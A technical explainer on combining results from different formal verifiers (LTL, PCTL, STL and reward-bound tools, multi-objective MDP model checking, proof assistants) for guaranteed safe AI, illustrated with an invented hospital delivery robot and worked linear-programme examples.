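# Combining results from different verifiers when parties state their requirements in different logics

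## Requirement languages, verifiers and the problem of combining results

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a stated requirement. An engineer describes the system in a model, writes the requirement as a formula in a language with an exact meaning, and runs a program called a verifier to check whether the model satisfies the formula. Chip makers and designers of communication protocols have used the method for decades. Researchers now also apply it to robots and other AI systems.

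No one formal language handles every kind of requirement equally well. There are languages for the order of events, for probabilities, for physical quantities that vary in continuous time, and for average costs, and each has its own verifiers. If several parties set requirements for one AI system, those requirements may be in several languages, and several tools may each report that the system meets the requirements they checked. Working out what these results together establish about the system is harder than it looks.

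### Guaranteed safe AI

For AI, the problem comes up in a family of proposals called guaranteed safe AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that testing can find failures but can't show that none remain. They give the example of ChatGPT, whose safeguards users got around within a day of its release, even though its developer had evaluated it for months. For high-risk systems, they want developers to supply a quantitative guarantee instead, and they define four objects that go into such a guarantee.

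A policy is the rule the AI system uses to choose its actions. It maps the history of observations and actions so far to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model describes mathematically how those actions affect the surroundings. For each state and action, it gives a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because the designers may not know the exact odds. If they do, the set contains a single distribution. A specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. A verifier computes or estimates that number, ideally with a certificate, which is evidence a simpler, independent program can check. The system qualifies if the number falls in a permissible range. For an ordinary yes-or-no requirement, the number is always 0 or 1.

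In this framework, the specification applies to the policy and the world model together, so a policy can be called safe only relative to a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore ask that the world model cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, over-approximate the real system, meaning it should allow at least every behaviour of that system.

Their informal definition allows a single specification, a set of them or a distribution over them, so it covers several parties with several requirements. In one worked example, they suggest giving a self-driving car a "rulebook", a partly ranked collection of rules, each written in whatever formalism suits it, such as a cost function, a temporal logic property, a bound on a probability or an automaton. But the formal definition has only one specification and one verifier for it, so whoever builds the system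 must work out how to get from a mixed rulebook to a single number.

The proposal has gained some official support. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, along with methods for assembling systems from smaller verified components. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency runs a similar programme. In the May 2026 revision of the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann argues that committing to any one modelling language would limit what the tools could be applied to, and sets the goal of a common substrate that can host many languages.

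### A delivery robot with four parties

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry medicine between wards. The ward staff want it to return to its dock whenever an alarm sounds, and never to reach a point after which it no longer recharges. The hospital's insurer will accept at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of a collision over 1,000 steps. A safety engineer wants the robot to stay at least half a metre from people for a continuous hour. The company that operates the robot wants the expected energy per delivery to be at most 9.5 watt-hours.

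This example is invented, but it closely resembles published ones. In *QANAD* (2024), a hospital urgently needs medicine delivered to Room D within ten minutes, with a 99.9% probability of success. Past deliveries suggest that one robot can't achieve that, so the plan sends two by different routes. *What to Do When You Can't Do It All* (2020) describes a hospital robot that must keep returning to several departments with first aid items or medicine, and states the task in temporal logic. The closest example is the mail robot in *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026), which has one probabilistic requirement, one about rewards and one temporal. The plan is to check all three with PRISM, a widely used verifier for probabilistic models.

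### Runs, Markov chains and decision processes

Stating the robot's requirements exactly takes formulas, and the simplest thing a formula can describe is a run. A run is one complete history of the system, given as a sequence of states. A state records whatever the modeller chose to track, such as the robot's location and battery level. Labels such as dock, charged or alarm mark the states of interest. A model without probabilities determines only which runs are possible.

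A Markov chain adds fixed probabilities for moving from each state to the next. For example, a robot in the corridor might reach the ward with probability 0.9 and wait behind a trolley with probability 0.1. A Markov decision process (MDP) also adds choices. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the verifier Storm, defines an MDP as a finite set of states with a starting state, a set of actions, and, for each state and each action available there, a probability distribution over next states, plus the labels. Once a policy settles every choice, the MDP becomes a Markov chain. As tutorial slides from PRISM's developers explicitly point out, an MDP's runs have no probabilities until a policy is fixed. Without one, there is no single probability of a collision.

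An MDP can include choices that the robot does not make, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest representing people this way. Nobody has an accurate probabilistic model of how a visitor walks down a corridor, but a modeller can list the possible movements and leave the choice among them open. The verifier must then check the requirement against every way of making that choice.

There is a mismatch here with the policies of guaranteed safe AI, because a policy on an MDP takes the exact state as input, whereas a real robot has only its observations. Volk and colleagues show the effect with their running example, a cooperative children's board game in which the players must pick all the fruit before a raven reaches the orchard. In a variant where someone steals an unknown amount of fruit before play starts, the best policy wins with probability 0.6657 if it can observe the trees and 0.6599 if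 it can't. The gap is small in this game but could be larger for a robot that is unsure which corridor it is in.

### The four languages

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes single runs. Its formulas combine labels using "not", "and", "or", "implies" and a few operators about time. *LeanLTL* (Vin and Miller, 2025) defines these time operators as follows. X p is true if p holds at the next step. F p ("finally") is true if p holds now or at some later step, and G p ("globally") if p holds now and at every later step. p U q ("until") is true if q holds at some point and p holds at every step before that.

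The ward staff's first requirement becomes G(alarm → F dock), which means that at every step, if the alarm is sounding, the robot is at its dock then or later. The second becomes GF charged, which means that at every step the battery is full then or later, so it is full infinitely often. Neither formula contains a deadline, so a robot that docks nine hours after the alarm satisfies the first. GF charged also concerns infinite runs, so nobody can confirm or refute it from a finite log.

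A model satisfies an LTL formula if all of its runs do. Vin and Miller treat a formula as the set of runs that satisfy it, so verification means checking whether every run of the model is in that set. Spin and SMV are typical verifiers for models without probabilities, and lecture slides from PRISM's developers contrast them with PRISM.

Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) describes states of a probabilistic model. Its inner formulas are true or false of a run, much as in LTL, and can limit the number of steps. For example, F≤k p is true of a run if p holds within k steps. The outer operator P turns such a formula into a claim about a state. P≤0.001[ψ] is true in a state if a run starting there satisfies ψ with probability at most 0.001. If the model still contains choices, the bound has to hold for all policies, according to the PRISM manual page *The P operator*.

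The insurer's requirement is P≤0.001[F≤1000 collision], evaluated in the robot's starting state. No single run satisfies or violates it, since a run that ends in a crash is compatible with a crash probability of 0.0005. If each step carries the same independent collision risk p, the requirement becomes 1 − (1 − p)^1000 ≤ 0.001, so p can be at most about one in a million. The 1,000 counts steps of the model. The modeller chooses how many seconds a step lasts, and the formula doesn't specify it.

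The safety engineer's half metre is awkward to express in both of these logics. A modeller can introduce a label "far enough", but the logic records only whether the label is true or false, not the distance behind it. Vin and Miller illustrate this with the distance to a car. If a model contains only a label for "closer than 100", it is impossible to deduce within LTL that a distance which keeps shrinking will eventually make the label true. Signal temporal logic (STL) keeps the number itself. Maler and Ničković (2004) introduced it in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals* for quantities that vary continuously.

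An STL formula is true or false of a signal, which is a function from time to values. Here the signal is d, the distance in metres from the robot to the nearest person. Basic formulas compare a value with a constant, as in d ≥ 0.5, and temporal operators carry time intervals. G[a,b] φ is true at time t if φ holds at every moment from t + a to t + b, and F[a,b] φ is true if φ holds at some moment in that span. Nested operators can express fairly intricate requirements. *Monitoring Properties of Analog and Mixed-Signal Circuits*, by Maler and Ničković, gives an example from circuit design in which a signal must always stay between −6 and 6, and whenever a trigger rises, the signal must settle to within 1 of zero in at most 600 time units and remain there for at least 300. The engineer's simpler requirement is G[0,3600](d ≥ 0.5), with time in seconds.

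STL tools are of two kinds, monitors and static verifiers, and a "yes" from a monitor establishes much less. A monitor checks the formula on one signal from a log or a simulation. *RTAMT* (2025) presents one designed with robots in mind. Maler and Ničković say that monitoring catches faults but does not guarantee full correctness. A static verifier covers every signal that a model can produce. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) presents one that automatically handles all initial states and all uncertain inputs, but only for linear systems, which excludes a robot controlled by a neural network.

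The operator's requirement is a reward bound. The modeller assigns a non-negative number to each combination of state and action, here the watt-hours it uses, and adds these numbers up along a run. Researchers call this quantity a "reward" even when it is something to keep low. The Markov chain's probabilities determine the expected value of the sum. In the notation of PRISM's *Reward-based properties*, R≤9.5[F delivered] is true in a state if the expected total from that state until delivery is at most 9.5 watt-hours. Other versions add up the reward over a fixed number of steps or an endless run, or take the long-run average. The tools also follow conventions about when an expectation counts as infinite.

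A reward bound limits only an average. If half the deliveries use 4 Wh and the other half use 15 Wh, the expected use is 9.5 Wh, which meets the operator's requirement, but a 12 Wh battery would run out on half the deliveries.

Storm and PRISM both compute such expectations. In *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, their report on a 2023 comparison of probabilistic verifiers, Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024) described tool support for expected rewards on Markov chains as broad and mature. They listed LTL queries among the more advanced problems for which support was still at an early stage.

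| Party | Requirement | Language | What the formula is true of | Typical tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ward staff | G(alarm → F dock) and GF charged | LTL | a run | Spin |
| Insurer | P≤0.001[F≤1000 collision] | PCTL | a state of a probabilistic model | PRISM |
| Safety engineer | G[0,3600](d ≥ 0.5) | STL | a signal | RTAMT |
| Operator | R≤9.5[F delivered] | reward bound | an expectation, taken from a state | Storm |

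Sometimes one of these tools can check every requirement, as the plan for the mail robot assumes. *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams* (2016) describes a case where one tool wasn't enough. The robot hands objects to people, and PRISM could compute that one of its requirements held with probability 0.8804. Another requirement was that the robot's hand move slower than 250 mm/s whenever it is within 10 cm of the person. The researchers couldn't state this requirement in the PRISM model, which had no proximity sensor and no way to set speeds or distances. They could have built a more detailed model, but that might have made verification intractable.

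### Four verdicts, one robot

Now suppose that all four tools answer "yes". It would be natural to report to the hospital that the robot meets all its requirements, but this doesn't follow. None of the four tools has examined the robot. Each has examined a model of it, and the full content of each answer has this form:

> This model satisfies this formula, under this semantics and these assumptions.

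The semantics is the rule that determines which behaviours or models make a formula true. A verdict here is the verifier's answer together with all of these items. The hospital's four verdicts may have very little in common. The ward staff's model might be a floor plan with battery levels and no probabilities, plus the assumption that a blocked corridor always clears eventually. The safety engineer's might consist of equations of motion and a top speed for people on foot. The insurer and the operator both need probabilities, but they may use different ones.

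Correct verdicts can even contradict each other when someone reads them as statements about the robot. Suppose that a step in the insurer's model lasts one second, that "collision" means contact with a person, and that PRISM has computed a 0.0004 probability of collision within 1,000 steps, which satisfies the insurer. The engineer's static verifier has shown that d never drops below half a metre during the first hour. The 1,000 seconds fall within that hour, so a collision during them is impossible in the engineer's model but has probability 0.0004 in the insurer's. Neither tool has made a mistake, and the insurer's model most likely includes sensor faults that the engineer's omits. But a hospital that combines the two results will treat the half-metre clearance as guaranteed, even though the insurer's model allows a collision.

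Changing the model can change a verifier's answer even when the formula and the tool stay the same. In the orchard game from the tutorial by Volk and colleagues, the players can win with probability 0.6314 if the die is fair. The tutorial then lets the chance of each face vary from 5/36 to 7/36 instead of fixing it at 1/6. The best achievable winning probability now lies between 0.4315, if the die varies against the players, and 0.7961, if it varies in their favour. A requirement of "at least 60%" therefore holds on the original model but fails on the pessimistic one.

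Dalrymple and colleagues propose a simple way to account for errors in the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a requirement verified over n steps should hold in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If the robot takes 1,000 steps and its model is extremely accurate, with ε equal to one in a million, this bound is about 0.999. The remaining 0.001 is as large as the insurer's entire allowance for collisions, so even if PRISM correctly verifies the requirement against the model, the real risk could be about twice what the insurer agreed to.

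The four verdicts may also concern different policies. Verifiers for MDPs can search for a good policy as well as check a given one, and *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) reports a clear trend towards using them for search. A "yes" from a search means some policy meets the requirement. In the orchard game, suppose one party wants a 63% chance of winning and another wants a 90% chance of picking all the cherries before the raven arrives. Both can get a "yes", but the winning policy that Storm returns collects all the cherries with probability only 0.7726. The 0.9121 that satisfies the second party comes from a different policy, which aims at cherries. Similarly, if the operator's energy figure comes from a search for the policy that uses the least energy, it may not apply to the policy the hospital is about to install.

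Ammann treats a version of this as an open problem for institutions: a party that didn't carry out the verification needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question. With four proofs, the hospital also needs to know that all four are about the same system and that their assumptions can all hold at once.

There are broadly four views on how to combine the results. On the one-model view, the parties build a single probabilistic model, usually an MDP, and express every requirement as a query on it. On the host-logic view, they define all their languages inside one expressive logic, such as that of the proof assistant Lean, where a small proof checker can check everything. On the proved-translations view, they keep their different languages and tools but must prove that each translation between languages preserves meaning. On the recorded-assumptions view, they keep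 the results separate and record the model, semantics and assumptions behind each one, so that engineers can openly debate which results are compatible.

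## One probabilistic model for every requirement

On the one-model view, the hospital's trouble comes from having four models, so the parties should agree on a single MDP. Each requirement becomes an objective, which is a bound on a probability or an expected total in that MDP. One verifier then checks all the objectives in a single query, a method called multi-objective model checking.

One advantage of a shared probabilistic model is that a "yes" to a query combining the objectives applies to a single policy, so the insurer's collision figure and the operator's energy figure can't come from different policies. All the objectives also share the same probabilities and step length. The calculation can reveal conflicts between the parties too. Suppose the engineer requires a guaranteed distance of half a metre and the insurer's collision probability is 0.0004. In a shared MDP, the distance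 drops below half a metre in every run with a collision, so the robot keeps its distance with probability at most 0.9996. If the engineer demands certainty, the answer is "no", and the engineer must either accept a probability or dispute the insurer's assumptions about sensor faults.

The approach also provides the single specification that guaranteed safe AI formally requires. This specification equals 1 if the policy meets every objective and 0 otherwise.

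### Turning requirements into states

Verifiers for MDPs are good at computing the probability of reaching a set of states and the expected total reward along the way. Most of the method is rewriting other requirements in terms of these two quantities by adding memory to the model's state.

*Automata with Generalized Rabin Pairs for Probabilistic Model Checking and LTL Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Gaiser and Křetínský, 2013) describes the standard procedure for LTL. The verifier translates the formula into a deterministic automaton, combines the automaton with the MDP, and solves the result. A deterministic automaton is a finite machine that reads the labels of a run one step at a time and always has exactly one next state. Its acceptance condition specifies which states must recur forever and which must eventually stop occurring.

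The ward staff's formula G(alarm → F dock) needs only two automaton states, "clear" and "pending". An alarm away from the dock moves the automaton to "pending", and reaching the dock moves it back to "clear". A run satisfies the formula if and only if the automaton is in "clear" infinitely often. Their other formula, GF charged, needs no memory beyond the current label.

The combined model is called the product. Its states are pairs, such as (corridor, pending), which means the robot is in the corridor and has not docked since an alarm. The robot's actions and their probabilities stay the same, and the automaton only records whether an alarm is pending. A floor plan with 10,000 states gives a product with at most 20,000.

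The verifier next looks for end components. An end component is a set of product states in which a policy can keep the robot forever, because no random outcome of the permitted actions leads outside the set. Those actions also let the robot get from any state in the set to any other, so a policy can visit all of them infinitely often with probability 1. If doing so meets the acceptance condition, a robot that reaches the component can satisfy the formula with probability 1. The highest probability of satisfying the formula is therefore the highest probability of reaching such a component, which the verifier can compute.

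The automaton has to be deterministic because the model has probabilities. For models without probabilities, a nondeterministic automaton is enough, and it is often much smaller. It can, for instance, take a transition that is right only if the battery never runs low from then on. In an MDP, that transition would have to be chosen before the random outcomes that decide whether it is right, so the probability computed on the product could be too low.

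To handle the step bound in F≤1000 collision, the modeller adds a step counter to the state. The counter runs from 0 to 1,000, and collisions after that don't count. A limit on the energy used in any single run would need a counter for watt-hours. As *Efficient Algorithms for Time- and Cost-Bounded Probabilistic Model Checking* (2016) notes, some optimal policy for such a bound depends only on the current state and the reward so far, so the counter is all the extra memory the policy needs. The operator's requirement needs no counter because it limits an expectation rather than a single run.

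STL takes more work because it uses continuous time, while an MDP moves in discrete steps. The modeller chooses a sampling interval, say one second, and labels a state "far" if the distance is at least half a metre. G[0,3600](d ≥ 0.5) then requires "far" to be true at 3,601 consecutive samples. A small automaton can monitor this by counting samples and moving to a failure state if "far" is ever false. The sampled formula is not quite equivalent to the engineer's original, because the robot could still come too close between two samples.

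Monitors for other STL formulas can be much larger. Suppose a door has to be open exactly ten seconds after each beep. With one sample per second, the monitor must record which of the last ten samples contained a beep, which gives 2^10 = 1,024 possibilities. With ten samples per second, there are 2^100. The MDP must also contain the distance in some form, so it has to track the positions of the robot and the people around it.

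Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that probabilistic timed automata, which combine clocks with random choices, have equivalent MDPs. No such general result covers the equations of motion that a safety engineer would normally use.

### Expected visits as a linear programme

Once each requirement is about reaching states or adding up rewards, the verifier must check whether one policy can meet all the limits. For k objectives, a point is a list of k numbers, one for each objective. Andriushchenko and colleagues call a point achievable if a single policy does at least as well as the corresponding number on every objective. For a collision probability or an energy total, doing at least as well means staying at or below the number.

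Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, showed how to decide this with a linear programme, which is a set of linear equations and inequalities that standard software can solve quickly. They start with the case in which every objective is the probability of reaching some set of target states, and the run stays put once it reaches a target. For every other state v and action a, the programme has a variable y(v,a), the expected number of times the policy takes action a in state v. These variables must satisfy a flow constraint at each such state:

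> Σ_a y(v,a) = α(v) + Σ_u Σ_a p(u,a,v) · y(u,a)

Here α(v) is the probability of starting in v, and p(u,a,v) is the probability that action a in state u leads to v. The left side is the expected number of departures from v, and the right side is the expected number of arrivals, counting a start in v as an arrival. No variable may be negative.

The expected number of arrivals at a target state equals the probability of ever reaching it, because a run can arrive there only once. Each objective therefore adds only one linear inequality, under which the expected arrivals at its targets must sum to at least the required probability. Before setting up the linear programme, the verifier removes states from which no target is reachable, since a policy could otherwise stay there forever and make the expected number of visits infinite.

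If the programme has a solution, the solution gives a policy that takes action a in state v with probability y(v,a) divided by the sum of the y-values at v. This policy may be random, but it depends only on the current state.

If the programme has no solution, no policy meets the objectives, however much memory it uses. The proof uses the fact that the points memoryless policies achieve form a convex set. If a policy with memory achieved a point outside this set, some weighting of the objectives would give it a higher total than every memoryless policy. But a weighted total is a single reward, and by a classical theorem some memoryless policy is optimal for a reward of this kind, so no such point exists.

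For several LTL formulas, Etessami and colleagues form the product of the model with an automaton for each formula. For every subset R of the formulas, they compute the states from which some policy satisfies all of R with probability 1. In those states they add an action, "commit to R", which leads to a new target state. The objective for each formula is then the probability of reaching a target whose subset contains that formula. The programme for reaching targets applies unchanged. In the original model, "commit to R" means switching to the policy that satisfies all of R with probability 1.

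The resulting policy may need memory as well as randomness. The running time is polynomial in the size of the MDP but can grow very quickly with the length of the formulas. The same method handles reward objectives, because an expected total reward is the sum of each action's reward times its expected number of uses. The University of Oxford's *PRISM Connect bundle*, an extension of PRISM, accepts queries that combine probabilistic LTL formulas with total rewards.

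### A robot with four states

Suppose the robot is at its dock with a delivery and can take either the basement or the main corridor. The basement is long but almost empty. In the corridor, a trolley blocks each attempt with probability 0.2, in which case the robot has to try again. A trip ends in the state "clean" if there was no collision and in "hit" if there was one. Both states count as delivered, because a nurse delivers the medicine by hand after a collision. In both, the robot is back on its charger and stays there. The numbers are invented.

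| State | Action | Energy | Next state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dock | basement | 12 Wh | clean 0.9998, hit 0.0002 |
| dock | corridor | 3 Wh | corridor 1 |
| corridor | go on | 4 Wh | corridor 0.2, clean 0.79888, hit 0.00112 |

The ward staff's formulas hold with probability 1 on either route, because the robot always ends up on its charger. Only the insurer's limit of 0.001 and the operator's limit of 9.5 Wh remain to be checked. The insurer's step counter is unnecessary because the model covers only one trip, which has a negligible chance of lasting more than 1,000 steps. The safety engineer's requirement would need a model that includes positions.

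Let b and c be the expected number of times the robot chooses the basement and the corridor, and g the expected number of attempts to get through the corridor. The linear programme is:

- Dock: b + c = 1
- Corridor: g = c + 0.2g
- Insurer: 0.0002b + 0.00112g ≤ 0.001
- Operator: 12b + 3c + 4g ≤ 9.5

The corridor equation gives g = 1.25c. If the robot always takes the corridor, it uses 8 Wh on average and collides with probability 0.0014, which is too high for the insurer. If it always takes the basement, it collides with probability only 0.0002 but uses 12 Wh. Two separate searches would therefore both succeed, but each would find a policy that the other party would reject.

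Mixing the routes meets both limits. With b = 0.35, c = 0.65 and g = 0.8125, the collision probability is 0.00098 and the expected energy is 9.4 Wh, so the point (0.001, 9.5) is achievable. Any value of c between 0.625 and 2/3 works. If the operator lowered the energy limit to 9 Wh, c would need to be at least 0.75. The collision probability would then be at least 0.0011, so (0.001, 9) is not achievable.

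The parties could also have the verifier find the lowest expected energy that the insurer's limit allows, which is about 9.33 Wh. Or they could ask for the whole Pareto curve, the set of achievable points where no objective can improve without another getting worse. In this model the curve is a straight line from (0.0014, 8) to (0.0002, 12). In larger models it can have too many corners to list in a reasonable time, but Etessami and colleagues show how to approximate it efficiently to any desired accuracy.

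A hospital may not want a robot that picks its route at random, because on 65% of trips it would take a route whose collision risk is above the insurer's limit. The risk is within the limit only when averaged over both routes. Storm can restrict the search to policies that don't randomise, but this example has only two such policies, and neither meets every requirement.

Anyone can also easily check the solution to the linear programme by putting the three numbers into the four lines above, without trusting the software that found them. The numbers are a simple certificate for this model, but they do not show that the model describes the hospital.

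### When the policy is already fixed

In guaranteed safe AI, the developer usually already has a policy and wants to verify it. This makes the task much easier, because a fixed policy turns the MDP into a Markov chain and leaves no trade-off to work out.

Under the policy that chooses the corridor with probability 0.65, the collision probability from the corridor, h, satisfies h = 0.00112 + 0.2h, so h = 0.0014. From the dock, the collision probability is 0.35 × 0.0002 + 0.65 × 0.0014 = 0.00098. The expected energy from the corridor, e, satisfies e = 4 + 0.2e, so e = 5, and from the dock it is 0.35 × 12 + 0.65 × (3 + 5) = 9.4. The two calculations are separate but use the same chain, and both limits hold for the same policy. If the policy is a neural network, the verifier must evaluate the network in each state of the model. If the policy also uses the history, the chain's states must include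 the policy's memory.

If the visitors' movements are unspecified, the verifier computes the worst case over them for each requirement. If every requirement passes in its own worst case, they all hold whatever the visitors do, and no linear programme is needed. So for a policy that already exists, most of the benefit of using one model comes from sharing it. The multi-objective method matters when the parties are still looking for a policy.

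During such a search, an MDP can't properly represent choices that someone else makes. The linear programme selects values for all the choices together, so its solution might meet the insurer's limit by making visitors step aside. Modelling the robot and the visitors as opponents requires a stochastic game, in which different players control different states, and fewer tools can handle several objectives for stochastic games than for MDPs.

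### Requirements that do not fit

PCTL formulas can contain other PCTL formulas. Suppose the ward staff wanted the robot to be close to its dock in the sense that, at every step, it has at least a 90% chance of docking within 20 steps, and they wanted this to hold throughout a run with probability at least 0.99:

> P≥0.99[G P≥0.9[F≤20 dock]]

An automaton can't check the inner formula by following the run's labels, because the formula's truth depends on what the robot would do from each state, which depends on the policy that the search hasn't found yet. If the policy is fixed, the verifier can compute the inner probability for every state, label the states where it is at least 0.9, and then check the outer formula as usual. PRISM and Storm also accept nested formulas on MDPs without a fixed policy. But under the standard semantics each P operator ranges over all policies separately, so the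 result doesn't show whether a single policy can satisfy the nested formula together with the insurer's and the operator's requirements.

What it means to satisfy an LTL formula changes slightly in the move to an MDP. In a model without probabilities, every run has to satisfy the formula. In one run of the four-state model, the trolley blocks the corridor forever and the robot never delivers anything, but that run has probability 0, so "F delivered" still holds with probability 1. The ward staff's original model needed an explicit assumption that blocked corridors eventually clear, and here the figure of 0.2 replaces it. The staff would probably accept this change, but someone should ask them.

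As with the stolen fruit in the orchard game, the best policy on the MDP may rely on information the robot doesn't have. *An Overview of Modest Models and Tools for Real Stochastic Timed Systems* (Hartmanns, 2022) gives an example with satellites that pass messages to each other over unreliable links. In the best policy on the MDP, one satellite sends its remaining copy of a message to another only if the other has not already received one, which the first satellite cannot know. Finding the best policy among those that each satellite could carry out is undecidable, so no algorithm can solve the problem exactly in every case. Hartmanns and colleagues instead sampled such policies at random and found good ones, but sampling can't show that a better one doesn't exist.

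### JANI, a shared model format

Parties can share one model and still use different tools. In 2016, developers of several quantitative verifiers defined JANI, a common file format for models. Before that, a developer who wanted to support another tool's models had to write code to read its modelling language and work out what each construct meant. According to Hartmanns, this takes considerable work. JANI files are for programs to write and read, so an engineer would normally write the model in a more convenient language and have a tool convert it.

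JANI is a standard file format for describing a system's components, their variables and transitions, and the properties to check. The Modest Toolset, Storm and the Python library Momba support it. Its largest test so far has been a public benchmark collection that contains every model in both its original language and JANI. Any tool that could read JANI could enter the 2019 and 2020 editions of QComp, a comparison of probabilistic verifiers. Andriushchenko and colleagues report the 2023 edition.

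The hospital could use JANI to give the same model to two verifiers and compare their answers. The parties would still have to agree on what goes into the model, such as how long a step lasts, how often sensors fail and whether a brush against a sleeve is a collision. A valid JANI file can also mistranslate what the engineer wrote.

### What the tools can combine

The 2023 comparison included a survey of which kinds of objective each tool could handle in multi-objective queries. EPMC is a probabilistic verifier written mostly in Java, MultiGain extends PRISM for long-run averages, and PRISM-games extends it for stochastic games.

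| Tool | Reaching states | Total reward | Long-run average | Step or reward bounds | LTL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPMC | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
| PRISM | yes | yes | no | steps only | yes |
| MultiGain | no | no | yes | no | yes |
| Storm | yes | yes | yes | yes | in order of priority |
| PRISM-games | only with probability 1 | yes | yes | no | no |

No tool covered every column. Storm came closest, but it handled several LTL formulas only in order of priority. It maximised the probability of the most important formula, then that of the next one among the policies that remained, and so on, so the parties could not each set their own threshold. Storm's *Releases* dates this feature to version 1.7.0. PRISM could compute Pareto curves for at most two objectives and MultiGain for at most three. Storm had no such limit, and EPMC did not compute the curves.

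PRISM suits the delivery robot best. PRISM's *Multi-objective Properties*, a page of its manual, explains that the probability of any LTL formula can serve as an objective. For the four-state robot, the query could be:

> multi(P>=1 [ G F "charged" ], P<=0.001 [ F "hit" ], R<=9.5 [ C ])

R with C is the expected total reward. In a larger model, the insurer's 1,000-step limit could be expressed as a step-bounded reward of 1 for the first collision, since the expected value of that reward is the probability of a collision. But if the operator wanted to limit average energy per hour over the robot's whole life, PRISM could not include that limit. MultiGain could combine the average with the LTL formulas, but not with the step bound unless the modeller added a counter to the model.

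Storm was the fastest of three tools on 46 queries about probabilities and total rewards, although the tools gave conflicting answers to some of them. By default, all three use value iteration, which improves numerical estimates step by step, instead of solving a linear programme. PRISM offers both methods.

Later releases have filled some gaps. Storm 1.11.0 (2025) can export the policy behind a multi-objective answer, and the hospital would need that export to install the policy the verifier had approved. Storm 1.12.0 (2026) improved multi-objective checking further, and Storm 1.14.0, from August 2026, added another solver for optimisation problems. PRISM 4.11 has fuller support for total rewards and can solve MDPs by linear programming in one more engine. None of these release announcements mentions a tool that combines all the kinds of objective in the table. MultiGain 2.0, the version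 in the comparison, had only recently added LTL.

### What the single model costs

For a long time, the automata were the main obstacle. A fairness condition says that if something keeps happening, something else must keep happening too. For example, if a ward keeps calling the robot, the robot must keep visiting that ward. Andriushchenko and colleagues recall that, about ten years before their report, the best translation available in PRISM turned one such condition into an automaton with 4 states. Two conditions gave more than ten thousand states, and the translation of three, as a hospital with three wards would need, would not finish in a week.

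They cite *Deterministic Automata for the (F,G)-fragment of LTL* (Křetínský and Esparza, 2012), which gives somewhat different figures for the older translator: 12 states for one condition, 17,527 for two and 1,304,706 for three, with the last taking more than a day. The growth is just as steep in both sets of figures. It came from translating in two stages. The translator first built a nondeterministic automaton, which can be exponentially larger than the formula, and then made it deterministic, which can add another exponential.

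For formulas whose only time operators are F and G, Křetínský and Esparza built the deterministic automaton directly from the formula, without an intermediate one. Their automata needed 5, 34 and 1,560 states for the same three cases. Chatterjee and colleagues then reduced the automaton for three fairness conditions to 64 states by allowing a richer acceptance condition. The three conditions involve six labels, each true or false, and the automaton only has to record which of the 2^6 = 64 combinations came last. The acceptance condition lists what must recur. Checking it takes little computation, because the verifier only has to test whether an end component contains a state of each required kind.

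The effect on running times was large. Chatterjee and colleagues tested three fairness conditions on a protocol that lets several processes take turns using a shared resource. With three processes, the model had only 2,368 states, yet the original PRISM ran out of time or memory. It finished in 122 seconds with the smaller automata, and in 7 seconds when it also used the richer acceptance condition. With five processes and 308,800 states, it finished only when it used both, taking about 20 minutes.

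Newer translators handle all of LTL, and Andriushchenko and colleagues judge that they now scale as well as translators to nondeterministic automata. PRISM can call them through a standard file format for automata, and Storm uses a translator called Spot. No translator can avoid producing enormous automata for some formulas, but the short formulas a hospital is likely to write should not be a problem.

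The size of the model is still a problem. The insurer's counter has 1,001 values and the engineer's has 3,601, so together they could multiply the number of states by about 3.6 million in the worst case. If both counters start together and each step lasts one second, they advance together and the factor is only 3,601. Even then, a model with a million combinations of positions and battery levels would grow to 3.6 billion states. Some algorithms avoid storing a copy of the model for each counter value, but they still have to store the original model.

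Hartmanns describes a team's attempt to calculate the probability of electrical noise within a given number of clock cycles on a computer chip with just four routers. With a fully detailed model, they couldn't analyse more than four cycles. They then simplified the model by hand, for example by replacing the contents of each buffer with a count of waiting packets. This let them analyse 30 cycles when packets arrived every other cycle. When packets arrived in bursts, the buffers regularly emptied, and they could analyse any number of cycles.

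A model of a hospital robot with a 1,000-step requirement and people moving around it would need similar simplifications, and each party would have to check that these preserve its own requirement. Counting the people in a corridor instead of tracking their positions may be fine for the operator's energy estimate, but it removes the distance that the safety engineer wants to limit.

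## One expressive logic with a small proof checker

A half-metre clearance fits awkwardly into a finite MDP, but it and the other parties' requirements are easy to write in ordinary mathematics. On the host-logic view, the parties therefore use a logic expressive enough for general mathematics. They define LTL, PCTL, STL, reward bounds and the robot's model in it, and state each claim that the policy meets a requirement as a theorem to prove.

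The tool for this is a proof assistant, such as Lean or Isabelle/HOL. Users write definitions and theorems in its logic and build proofs with the help of search programs called tactics. A small program called the kernel then checks every step and rejects faulty proofs, whether a person, a tactic or an AI system found them. The hospital would have to trust one kernel instead of the entire code of four verifiers.

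### Theorems that combine

The parties can combine their results using the logic's ordinary rules. If they have four theorems about one policy, the rule for "and" turns them into a single theorem. It has the hypotheses of all four, so the ward staff's assumption that a blocked corridor always clears has to appear in its statement. If the insurer's theorem is about one model and the engineer's is about another, the combined theorem is about both. Anyone who wants a claim about one robot must then state how the two models relate, and either prove that relation or add it as a hypothesis.

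Adding it as a hypothesis is dangerous because it can introduce a contradiction, from which any statement follows. In the earlier example, a collision had probability 0 in the engineer's model and 0.0004 in the insurer's. If the parties assumed that both models give the robot's exact collision probability, the kernel would accept a proof that the robot uses no energy at all. To guard against this, the parties should also prove that their hypotheses can all hold together, for example by constructing one model that satisfies them.

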